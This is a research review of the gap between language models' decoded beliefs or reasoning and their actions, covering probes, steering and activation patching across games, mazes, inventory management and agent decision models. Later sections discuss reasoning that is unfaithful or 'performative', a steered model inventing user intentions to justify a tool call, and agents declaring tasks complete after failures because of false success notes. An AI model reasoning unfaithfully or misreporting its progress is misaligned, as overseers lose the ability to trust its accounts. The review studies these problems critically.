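The 95% figure is a poor measure of how badly the models played, because it counts any gain, however small. A model gives some probability to both actions, so on average it earns less than a player who always takes the better one. The best reply to the decoded belief therefore earns more than the model's own play whenever that reply is the better action, even if the model would have chosen it 99% of the time. In effect, the 95% measures how often the decoded belief identifies the better action.

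Llama's play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement from random to optimal play. Replying optimally to its decoded belief would have achieved 96.2%. A player who picked the better action about 67% of the time would do as well as Llama did, if the player's mistakes were unrelated to the stakes.

Failure to use beliefs doesn't explain all of this loss. In about half of the games, one action is better whatever the opponent does. These games have higher stakes on average, because the advantage of the better action never reverses. A player who took the better action in all of them and tossed a coin in the rest would get more than halfway from random to optimal play. Llama got about a third of the way, so it must have lost points in games where its belief was irrelevant, unless it did worse than a coin toss in the others.

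Steering tests more directly whether the decoded belief affects the move. Sobotka and colleagues steered along the probe's direction, then checked whether the action probabilities moved closer to those in a run where the targeted fact was true. In matrix games they did so in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, steering gpt-oss-20B did about as well as chance. Steering also did no better than chance in The Chameleon, but the direction there came from the untrained word comparison, so a weak effect is unsurprising.

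The result for matrix games suggests that the decoded belief has some causal effect on play. It's harder to say whether 70% is low, because a good player would ignore its belief in games where one action is always better, so steering should change nothing there. The measure also records only whether play moved towards the target, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one.

The information seems to last long enough to be useful, since the hidden variables were often most decodable in the later layers, where the action forms. When Llama inferred the opponent's type, decoding accuracy jumped around layer 30, and the model's upcoming action became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. This order is consistent with the inference feeding into the action, but the evidence is only correlational.

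Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the action probabilities considerably but did not reliably raise payoffs, so the poor play can't be due only to the belief being hard to access in the hidden states. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), GPT-5.4, a stronger model, made better choices in a hiding-and-seeking game when the prompt supplied correct beliefs about the opponent. But a simple rule about which direction to go could also have made use of those beliefs, so we can't tell much from this result about how the model used them.

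The models' preference for the letter A explains part of the loss. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this preference, and when B was the best reply, the models gave it more probability than they did without the stated belief. GPT-5.4 mini favoured B instead, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had little bias towards either letter.

The game history may be another source of error. In the belief experiments, a random strategy generated the moves attributed to the model, so the prompt described a player who often chose badly. If the payoff experiments used similar histories, a model that continues patterns in its prompt would play badly whatever it believed about the opponent. Schmied and colleagues found this tendency in a small model, Gemma 2 2B. When shown histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times, it chose that action 96% of the time, even when another had earned a higher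 reward. Gemma 2 27B did so only 14% of the time, so the tendency may be much weaker in a model as large as Llama 3.1 70B.

### Correct calculations and greedy choices

Schmied and colleagues measured a similar gap with written reasoning in place of probes, in the button-pressing game described earlier, where Gemma 2 27B had to calculate each button's UCB value and act on the result. The model played 64 games of 50 steps. They counted a calculation as correct if it put the right button on top, even when the numbers were slightly off. Their breakdown covers all of the model's decisions:

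| Written calculation | Greedy button | Optimal button | Other button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The 58% and 21% are shares of all decisions, although the text of the paper describes them as shares of the decisions with correct calculations. When its calculations were correct, the model pressed the greedy button 64% of the time and the optimal one 24%. The top row adds up to about 90%, slightly more than the 87% that Schmied and colleagues report as correct.

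In the April 2025 version, Schmied and colleagues define a choice as greedy if it has the highest value among the buttons tried so far. UCB gives an untried button an infinite value. Once the model has tried every button, the greedy choice is also the optimal one, and they count it as optimal. Every greedy choice in the table was therefore a mistake the model made while at least one button was still untried.

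The gap here is mostly one repeated error, in which the model calculates that it should press an untried button but presses a familiar one. Neglecting a single button can produce dozens of these errors in one game, so the 3,200 decisions are much weaker evidence than 3,200 independent ones would be. When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every button at the start, Gemma 2 27B performed nearly as well as UCB. It seems to have chosen well among familiar buttons and had trouble mainly with trying new ones.

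They then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Gemma 2 models on their own reasoning, rewarding them for the points they won. For both the 2B and 9B models, this narrowed the gap between their total points and what they would have won by always pressing the best button. It also raised the share of buttons that the 2B model tried by 12%. Adding a bonus for untried buttons during training raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. Models trained on examples of UCB play performed almost as well as UCB, whether or not the examples included the calculations.

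Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrowed the knowing-doing gap. But their main results for the trained models measure rewards and exploration, and their breakdown of calculations and actions is for the 27B model before reinforcement learning. Better exploration should reduce the kind of error in the table, but these results don't show how often a trained model acts on a correct calculation.

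*PaperGuide* (2026) makes a more direct comparison in a similar game with three buttons. When its trained 7B model reasoned correctly, it chose the correct action 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. But the models reasoned correctly in only 16.5% and 13.7% of steps, respectively, so these rates come from a small and possibly unusual set of decisions.

### Newer models and written reasoning

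In simple games, the gap is smaller for newer models. Sobotka and colleagues report that replying optimally to its own stated belief would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5% of two-action matrix games, and in 28.1% of games with three actions per player. The contrast with 95% for the older models may be exaggerated. If GPT-5.4 mini puts almost all its probability on one action, it can gain noticeably only when that action is wrong, whereas a less decisive model shows a gain even when it leans the right way.

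Models still have trouble with larger tasks. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Weekly reports gave only noisy signs of problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier, and the models had to explain each order in writing. Each model named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problem began.

Deb and Krishnan scored the models' costs on a scale where 0 means the same cost as a simple ordering rule that ignores all the warning signs, and 1 means the same cost as a program that reads the same reports and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

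| Model | Hidden problems named | Cost score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

Grok and DeepSeek would have done better on average by following the simple rule. Their written explanations suggest that they often overreacted. In one run, DeepSeek correctly identified a two-week canal closure, then ordered 80 units on top of 117 already in transit, although customers bought only about 20 a week. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 underreacted. It identified congestion at the port but still counted the units delayed by it as available stock, and ordered nothing while its shelves were empty.

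These cases are persuasive, but a model can name a problem without having a fully accurate belief about it. The right order depends on how long the congestion will last, and the models received only a general description of how the problems develop, while the reference program had the exact probabilities. Some of the difference in cost may therefore come from poor forecasts.

A failure to act also does not explain every shortage. When disruptions lasted for many weeks, the models ran short in 34% to 43% of the affected weeks in which they had named a problem. Across all the scenarios, every model ran short more often in weeks when it had named the problem than in weeks when it had missed it. Deb and Krishnan point out that severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages.

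Written reasoning may help a model act on what it has worked out. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests this on tasks that always require an external tool, comparing whether a model judges that it needs the tool with whether it calls it. The paper takes the share of cases with a correct judgement and a wrong action, and subtracts the share with a wrong judgement and a correct action. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons before acting. The standard version therefore judged correctly but failed to call the tool much more often than the reverse, and this imbalance almost disappeared with reasoning. The small difference does not show that mismatches became rare, because the two kinds could be about equally common.

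## How a choice forms while the model reasons

When a model reasons in writing before it acts, its choice can form at any point between the end of the prompt and the action. Researchers look for that point by probing the hidden states at several moments, or by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer immediately. Mazes suit this work because a planning program can calculate the best move both on the true map and on any map a probe decodes from the model.

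### Moves that fit a mistaken map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in mazes from 7 to 15 cells wide. The prompt showed the whole maze as text, including the agent's position and the goal. The model reasoned briefly, then output one move. On average across maze sizes, about 87% of its moves lay on a shortest path to the goal.

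The probe used to decode the model's map takes hidden states from the end of the prompt, plus the coordinates of one cell, and predicts what that cell contains. Running it on every cell produces a map. A small neural network used as the probe got about 70% of cells right. It roughly located the agent and the goal, with its best guesses less than two cells off on average, but it missed many walls.

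A linear probe scored only 39.1% in the 11 × 11 mazes, against 75.7% for the network, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly. But a linear probe would fail at this task however the model stored the map, because it adds a score from the hidden states to a score from the coordinates. The hidden states are the same for every cell in a maze, so they can't help the probe identify which cell holds the agent.

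The decoded maps are also blurred, with several neighbouring cells labelled as the agent. Arghal and colleagues interpret the blur as the model's uncertainty, but some of it may come from the probe's training. They repeated the rare agent and goal examples until these were as common as the other types, which encourages a probe to overuse those labels.

They then checked the agent's mistakes against the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the decoded one, ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in sparse ones. If the agent acted on the decoded map, over half of these mistakes were errors of perception, and in those cases its action matched its assessment.

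The reverse also happened often, with moves that were wrong on the decoded map but right on the true one. Combining the reported rates gives roughly this breakdown:

| Moves out of 100 | 7 × 7 mazes | 15 × 15 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both maps | 89 | 66 |
| Right on the true map only | 9 | 13 |
| Right on the decoded map only | 1 | 13 |
| Wrong on both | 1 | 8 |

In the small mazes, far more moves fit only the true map than fit only the decoded map, so the agent must have used information that the probe missed. In the largest mazes, the two maps predict the agent's moves equally well. The decoded map fits about 60% of the agent's mistakes there, but to show that the agent was following it, we would want to know how many mistakes a map with random errors of the same size would fit.

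Arghal and colleagues also allowed for blur in the decoded maps by counting a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then accounted for more moves than the true map did. But every extra position makes more moves count as right, so the number would have risen even for an agent moving at random.

The agent might make some mistakes even with a perfect map. In one variant, the maze contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

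After reasoning, the accuracy of decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The last tokens of the reasoning have to prepare a move, and the model can still access the maze in the prompt through attention, so the drop in map accuracy doesn't mean that the model lost track of the maze.

### One maze before and after reasoning

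Okcu and colleagues examined this change more closely in 200 runs of the same model in the maze with a key, a door and a goal. For each of the 3,194 decisions in these runs, they compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to choose straight after the prompt. They calculated the belief-action gap R and the value of perfect information I for both moves, using the probes and fitted values described earlier. In the table, "unseen states" are states the probes were not trained on.

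| | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Entropy of decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

R fell by over 40%, although the decoded belief became less precise. On unseen states, the probe for the agent's position was exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. Its top prediction was within one cell of the correct position 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% after. Accuracy for the key and the door fell from 100% to just under 90%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions closer to beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

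The fall in R is hard to interpret because a vaguer belief can lower R by itself. Vagueness affects the total less, and the total hardly changed on unseen states.

Another problem is that Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values to the moves before reasoning and another to the moves after, so the two values of R come from different scales. The first set is also barely informative, since it predicts moves with 29.2% accuracy, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

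The forced moves may partly explain the poor fit. Without reasoning, the model strongly favours going right. In decisions where it eventually went right, it gave that move a probability of 0.66 from the start, compared with 0.14 for the eventual move when it went up or down. A fitted model that assigns values to places can't easily represent this habit.

Okcu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 2,465 decisions for which every probe was correct both times, and R again fell by over 40%. This offers only limited reassurance, because nearly all of those decisions came from states in the probes' training data. Only 762 of all the decisions involved unseen states, and the position probe was rarely exact on those.

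The wall collisions mentioned earlier are the most direct examples in this maze of a gap between assessment and action, but there are only three. The model also reported the blocked way only in a separate query, which may have directed it to a cell it had never checked while choosing its move. It usually answered such questions correctly, getting 93.9% of those about neighbouring walls right across 33 states chosen for studying failures. The collisions show that the model could have learned from the prompt that the way was blocked, but not whether it had done so when it moved.

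### When the preferred move stops changing

To follow choices as they formed, Okcu and colleagues cut the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, for 1,276 decisions from 95 runs. At each cut, they added a fixed request for an answer and measured the probability of each of the four moves. The probability of the move the model eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter.

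The model counts as committed to a move once its most probable move stops changing for good. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, with about 520 tokens left. In 753 decisions, the model also stated its final choice at an identifiable point in the text. The forced answer had almost always settled before that point, by a median of 523 tokens.

Commitment in this sense can be identified only afterwards, since any sequence of changing preferences has a last change. The model switched moves six times on average before committing. If six switches fell at random, the last would come about 86% of the way through, so a median of 49% suggests that choices settle early. This comparison would be weaker if many decisions had only one or two switches, which is possible even with an average of six. But an early preference isn't necessarily final. After giving its eventual move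 a probability above 0.9, the model still switched away from it at least once in 8.9% of cases.

The model's written reasoning changed around the same time. Before commitment, 68% of sentences described the maze and 25% worked on a solution. Afterwards, the shares were 29% and 45%. gpt-oss-20b labeled the sentences itself, and about three-quarters of its labels were correct for both kinds. So the model did much of its written problem-solving after its preference had stopped changing. That later reasoning may have been redundant, or the model may have been checking its choice and happened to confirm it.

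Okcu and colleagues tested whether the model's preferred move changed because it had corrected a misreading of the maze, in which case its answers about the maze should change at the same moment. At each sentence boundary in 46 decisions, they asked the model whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers became right or wrong in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of them. The answers' average accuracy was 82.8% before commitment and 83.0% after it.

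This is good evidence that the model does not usually change its move because it has corrected a mistake about a nearby wall. But the six questions cover only the agent's immediate surroundings and the state of the key and door, and the best move also depends on the route ahead. If the model discovers a dead end five cells away, it should change its move, but its answers to all six questions would stay the same. The model's beliefs about the route may well have changed in many of the other 668 cases.

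The answers were still related to later mistakes. Okcu and colleagues tried to predict whether a model that preferred a best move would abandon it within the next three sentences. Adding the answers to a predictor based on the model's confidence and progress raised its average precision from 0.273 to 0.334. Random ranking scored 0.066.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

Cutting the reasoning short shows when a preference forms, but not what produces it. Okcu and colleagues therefore gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model mostly followed the reasoning, giving a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that reasoning had originally led to and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move originally chosen for the prompt. The result was similar whether they used the first 10% of the reasoning or the first 90%.

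Adding a single sentence often changed the model's move. The sentence began with a phrase about looking at the grid again, followed by a claim that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it switched to the suggested move every time. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

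In both experiments the model had to answer immediately after the inserted text, so the results show a strong effect on its answer at that moment. If it had been free to continue reasoning, it might have noticed that the borrowed reasoning described a different position, or checked the suggested move and rejected it.

Editing the activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited the residual stream over the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict how decisive the model was with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of the same size. Replacing the activations over all 12 tokens with those from a run that preferred another move produced that run's move in 20.8% of pairs at the best layer tested.

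This result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information the probe decoded. The probe predicted how strongly the model favoured any move, while the edits tried to change which move it favoured. The edits also left the earlier reasoning intact, and the model could read it again through attention when it answered. Okcu and colleagues caution that they had no steering direction known to work in this model, so the method may have been at fault.

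Arghal and colleagues got a similar result with activation patching, copying hidden states between two versions of a maze that called for different moves. Copying at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying at all layers did change it, provided they copied the hidden states at the maze tokens or at the token just before the action. The information behind a move may be spread over many layers. If so, an edit at one layer will fail even if the model relies on the information being edited.

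### Answers that settle before the reasoning ends

Models also settle early on exam questions, though how early depends on the question and the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from part of their reasoning. They trained a probe that combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far, forced the model to answer at that point, and had another language model predict the answer from the text alone.

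On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text reader's was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the corresponding differences were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227.

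Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. In one example, the probe assigned one answer a probability over 90% from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

The gap at the very start of the reasoning comes partly from how the comparison was set up. The text reader had to say whether the reasoning had reached an answer, and it could reply "N/A", which discouraged it from solving the question itself. It was therefore unlikely to succeed when it had little or no text to read. On easy questions, then, the early gap mainly shows that the model didn't need to reason.

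High confidence early on can't be treated as a final decision, as another example from Boppana and colleagues shows. The model was asked what a print statement produces in Python 3, and the probe reached 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the text turned to the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. Across DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easier questions, backtracking and similar turns were about half as frequent when the probe's confidence stayed high throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045). This suggests that such turns often reflect real uncertainty, although neither the turn in the text nor the shift in the probe consistently came first.

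Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, dropped the questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning, and they call the sentence that raised its confidence most the commitment boundary. This boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the set of questions, but only 13% to 23% of the way through for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. So even on questions that a model can't answer correctly without reasoning, the first part of the reasoning may be enough.

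The range for gpt-oss-20b includes the 49% that Okcu and colleagues found in the maze, but the two figures measure different things. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's confidence changed suddenly on a set of maths problems, with the largest jump typically 4.6 times the second largest. In the maze, the same model's preferences sharpened gradually. This may be because choosing a move can involve weighing several routes that are nearly as good, while a maths problem often depends on one step.

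Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later text matters by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems, then forcing the model to answer again. The table shows how often the model gave its original answer.

| Numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The test that altered the earlier numbers also removed everything after the boundary, while the test that altered the later numbers left the earlier text intact, so the model could still get the answer from there. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. This suggests that the later text has some influence, although corrupted numbers may also mislead a model that would have done fine without any later text.

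### Choices that probes find before any reasoning

For some decisions, a probe can predict the outcome before the model has written anything. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined the choice between calling a tool and replying without one, using Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Its accuracy fell early in the reasoning and recovered by the end.

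A probe could score highly at this point even if the model hasn't chosen yet. The prompt lists the available tools, and sometimes there are none, or none that suit the request. A probe that detects this mismatch between the request and the tools would predict the action well. Comparing the probe's predictions with predictions made from the text alone would help here.

*Why2Speak* (2026) includes that comparison, for a model that decides whether to intervene in a conversation. When the model was going to reason first, a probe on the prompt predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a text-only baseline. The decision became much easier to decode only near the end of the reasoning. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the same position scored 0.997, against 0.621 for the text-only baseline. A high score is expected there because the model was about to output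 its decision, but it shows that the low score before reasoning wasn't due to a poor probe or a badly chosen token. In this task, the model seems to have formed its decision while it reasoned.

Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models with the average difference between the hidden states that preceded tool calls and those that didn't. At the highest strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction, while a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. Okcu and colleagues' steering did no better than chance, but they edited only 12 tokens and had to steer the model toward one of four moves. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout the prompt and the reasoning, and only needed to change a yes-or-no choice.

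### What early settling says about faithfulness

Written reasoning is useful for oversight only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its action. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of faithfulness. Temporal faithfulness fails if the model keeps writing after its answer could already be extracted. Logical faithfulness requires that the written steps support the answer, and causal faithfulness requires that they produced it.

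Early settling is direct evidence only about when the model reached its answer. A model that solves a problem in ten sentences and then restates the solution in twenty more fails the temporal test, but its first ten sentences may be a valid and accurate account of how it got the answer. In the maze and on the maths problems, changing the earlier text often changed the forced answer, which is evidence that the text before commitment helps determine the answer.

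In other cases, the answer is available before the model writes any text. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's immediate forecast matched its usual answer after reasoning on 67% of questions. The model didn't need the reasoning to reach those answers, but the reasoning might still have affected the outcome. For example, a model might use its reasoning to check its first answer, and keep that answer only because the check passed. Its final answer would be the same as if the reasoning had been filler. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) acknowledges this limit of early answering, which tests whether reasoning was necessary, not whether it had any causal influence.

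A late change of answer also does not prove that the reasoning is faithful. The written steps could contain everything needed for the answer while the model still takes a shortcut from the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that is sufficient for the answer from reasoning that the model relies on. Forcing the model to answer is itself an intervention, and Scalena and colleagues note that it pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating.

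The steering experiments on tool calls test causal faithfulness more directly, because the researchers know what changed the decision. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering towards a tool call, it wrote that the request was about playing music, not adjusting the volume, but then set the volume to 100 anyway. On one benchmark, two other language models classified how Qwen3-4B's reasoning changed when steering induced a tool call. Of the 58 reversals on which they agreed, they classified 53 as cases where the model invented facts or user intentions to support the call.

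Esakkiraja and colleagues see this as the model justifying a decision after the fact. The written reasons do omit the added vector, which caused the change. But the vector was active while the model wrote, so it may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the action. Qwen3-4B's results fit that explanation. At the highest strength, steering towards a tool call on the same benchmark reversed 62% of decisions when the model reasoned and 29% when it didn't. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, it is unclear why it would roughly double the effect.

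## Whether the last step worked

A poor move in a game or maze can have many causes, because the right move depends on several facts. The decision in the Wi-Fi case depends mainly on whether the last tap took effect. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave a model the conflicting record and screen, it assigned a probability of 0.65 to "stop". Their linear probe of the model's hidden states, trained on tasks with other goals, gave a probability of 0.00 that the step had worked.

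This test uses a decision model, which reads a description of the situation and a question with a fixed list of options, then gives each option a probability in a single pass. It writes nothing, so no written reasoning comes between its hidden states and its choice. TypeSafe AI released one such model, Jev, in early access on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026).

Decision models use little enough compute to make an agent's many small choices, often from notes that a larger language model writes. But in *General Decision Models* (2026), customer-service agents completed fewer tasks when the decision model Jev selected their actions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues cite a similar test on Android phones, where the success rate fell by 13 to 18 percentage points, partly because the agents declared tasks complete too early.

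### Five versions of one decision

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built 1,235 decision points in three settings. The phone setting uses text descriptions of real screens from 245 Android apps, ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. At each point, one option makes sense only if the last step worked, and choosing it counts as committing. That option is declaring the task complete in the phone setting, moving on to the next part of the task in ALFWorld, and buying the product in WebShop.

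Each decision point has five versions, with the same goal and question. For the Wi-Fi task, they would look like this:

| Version | Tap in the log? | Switch on screen | Note claiming success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | yes | on | no |
| Worked, claimed | yes | on | yes |
| Not tried | no | off | no |
| Failed | yes | off | no |
| Failed, claimed | yes | off | yes |

If L is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to committing, three differences measure what each input contributes:

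observation effect = L(worked) − L(failed)

log effect = L(failed) − L(not tried)

claim effect = L(failed, claimed) − L(failed)

An effect of 0.7 roughly doubles the probability. The next table gives the average effects for the four models tested in all three settings. One is Jev, and the other three come from two open-weight families, decider and Kev. The names of these three include their size in billions of parameters. The first column of figures shows how often the model committed in the "failed, claimed" version.

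| Setting and model | Commits after a claimed failure | Observation effect | Log effect | Claim effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, decider-4b | 95% | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Phones, Kev-4B | 96% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Phones, decider-12b | 84% | 0.21 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| Phones, Jev | 88% | 0.61 | 2.31 | 0.95 |
| ALFWorld, decider-4b | 90% | 1.19 | 2.60 | 1.28 |
| ALFWorld, Kev-4B | 80% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
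| ALFWorld, decider-12b | 97% | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| ALFWorld, Jev | 95% | 0.98 | 4.41 | 1.16 |
| WebShop, decider-4b | 100% | 0.02 | 3.71 | 0.07 |
| WebShop, Kev-4B | 53% | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| WebShop, decider-12b | 99% | −0.09 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| WebShop, Jev | 99% | 0.20 | 2.75 | 0.57 |

In all 12 rows, the log or the claim has a larger effect than the observation. The gap is smallest for Kev-4B in ALFWorld, where the claim's effect exceeds the observation's by 0.04 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.07).

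These effects may exaggerate how much more the log matters than the screen, because no version shows success on the screen without the tap in the log. Suppose a model commits with probability 0.10 when neither source suggests success, 0.80 when either one does, and 0.82 when both do. It treats the two sources equally, but the log effect would be 2.08 and the observation effect only 0.02, because the observation effect is measured only when the log already suggests success.

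The commitment rates don't have this problem. When the record describes a failed step as a success, the models commit in 53% to 100% of cases, even though the observation they have just read contradicts the record.

The false claims in this test are fixed sentences, so Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also had a language model write the notes. They gave Qwen3.5-9B the identical screens from before and after each failed phone step and asked for a note summarizing the step. Of the 200 notes, 78 falsely described the step as successful. The same model made that count, and no human checked it. Given one of these false notes, decider-4b declared the task complete in 77% of cases, Kev-4B in 94% and Jev in 80%. With an honest note, the rates were 26%, 48% and 27%.

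The bias doesn't seem to come from training models to make decisions. Qwen3.5-4B, the language model both 4B decision models are built on, already had a claim effect of 0.51 and an observation effect of only 0.02 on phones. Size may help a little, because the observation had the largest effect of the three for Kev-9B on phones, but Kev-9B still declared the task complete after 65% of claimed failures.

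### What the probe adds to the model's own output

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained probes at the position where the model reads out its answer, to test whether the hidden states encode the failure. The table compares each probe's AUROC on held-out data with the AUROC of the model's own probability of committing. It covers only the two versions that contain a claim of success, so a probe can't score well by detecting the claim.

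| Model | Phones, output | Phones, probe | ALFWorld, output | ALFWorld, probe | WebShop, output | WebShop, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Kev-4B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| decider-12b | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Jev | 0.68 | – | 0.89 | – | 0.52 | – |

TypeSafe AI doesn't publish Jev's weights, so nobody outside the company can probe it.

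The ALFWorld result for decider-4b differs from the other failures. The model's output ranks successful steps above failed ones almost perfectly, yet the model still commits after 90% of claimed failures. A claimed failure lowers the probability of committing, but rarely enough to make another option more likely. A stricter threshold for committing would fix much of this without a probe.

The probes' perfect scores show that information about the failure reaches the position where the model produces its answer, but not that the model worked out anything about the failure. The input text already reveals it. ALFWorld prints "Nothing happens." after a failed command, and the WebShop page shows the required options as unselected. A classifier that reads only the input text also scores 1.00 in both settings.

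Deleting the agent's record from the input gives a stronger result for WebShop. With the record, decider-4b buys after 99.7% of failed steps, compared with 6% without it. The model can therefore read the page and act on it when no record contradicts the page.

Failure is harder for a probe to detect on phones, because no fixed phrase marks it and it depends on the goal. A switch that is off, for example, means failure only if the task was to turn it on. The text classifier scored only 0.59 on phones, but it was a weak baseline because it received the screen text without the goal. Asking the model directly whether it has achieved the goal gives a more useful comparison. For decider-4b, the answers had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successful and failed steps) of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for the probe. The hidden states therefore contain information about the outcome that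 appears in neither the model's choice nor its answer to a direct question.

But on phones, the record doesn't fully explain why the model fails to use this information. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues deleted the record, decider-4b's output still barely separated successful steps from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.53. The model also became far too cautious and declined to declare the task complete after 93% of successful steps. Deleting the record doesn't make the model use the screen, and it removes information about progress that the model needs.

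### Where the observation and the record take effect

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used activation patching to find the layers at which each input affects the choice. They patched the answer position one layer at a time, between versions of the same decision. In decider-4b, which has 32 layers, the results were:

- **Before layer 16:** Patching had no effect.
- **Layer 24:** Patching restored 60% of the observation effect on phones and 72% in ALFWorld, but only 25% and 21% of the claim effect. For the logged clicks in WebShop, the share was 12%.
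- **Layer 30:** The claim reached 62% on phones and 46% in ALFWorld, and the logged clicks in WebShop reached 61%.

The order was the same in decider-12b, which has 48 layers. The table gives the share of each effect that patching restored.

| Setting and effect | Layer 28 | Layer 32 | Layer 36 | Layer 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, observation | 23% | 66% | 82% | 95% |
| Phones, log | 6% | 42% | 68% | 85% |
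| Phones, claim | 5% | 38% | 67% | 85% |
| ALFWorld, observation | 7% | 50% | 70% | 87% |
| ALFWorld, log | 4% | 31% | 50% | 74% |
| ALFWorld, claim | 2% | 22% | 40% | 67% |
| WebShop, observation | 5% | 46% | 69% | 88% |
| WebShop, log | 1% | 10% | 32% | 63% |
| WebShop, claim | 3% | 22% | 44% | 73% |

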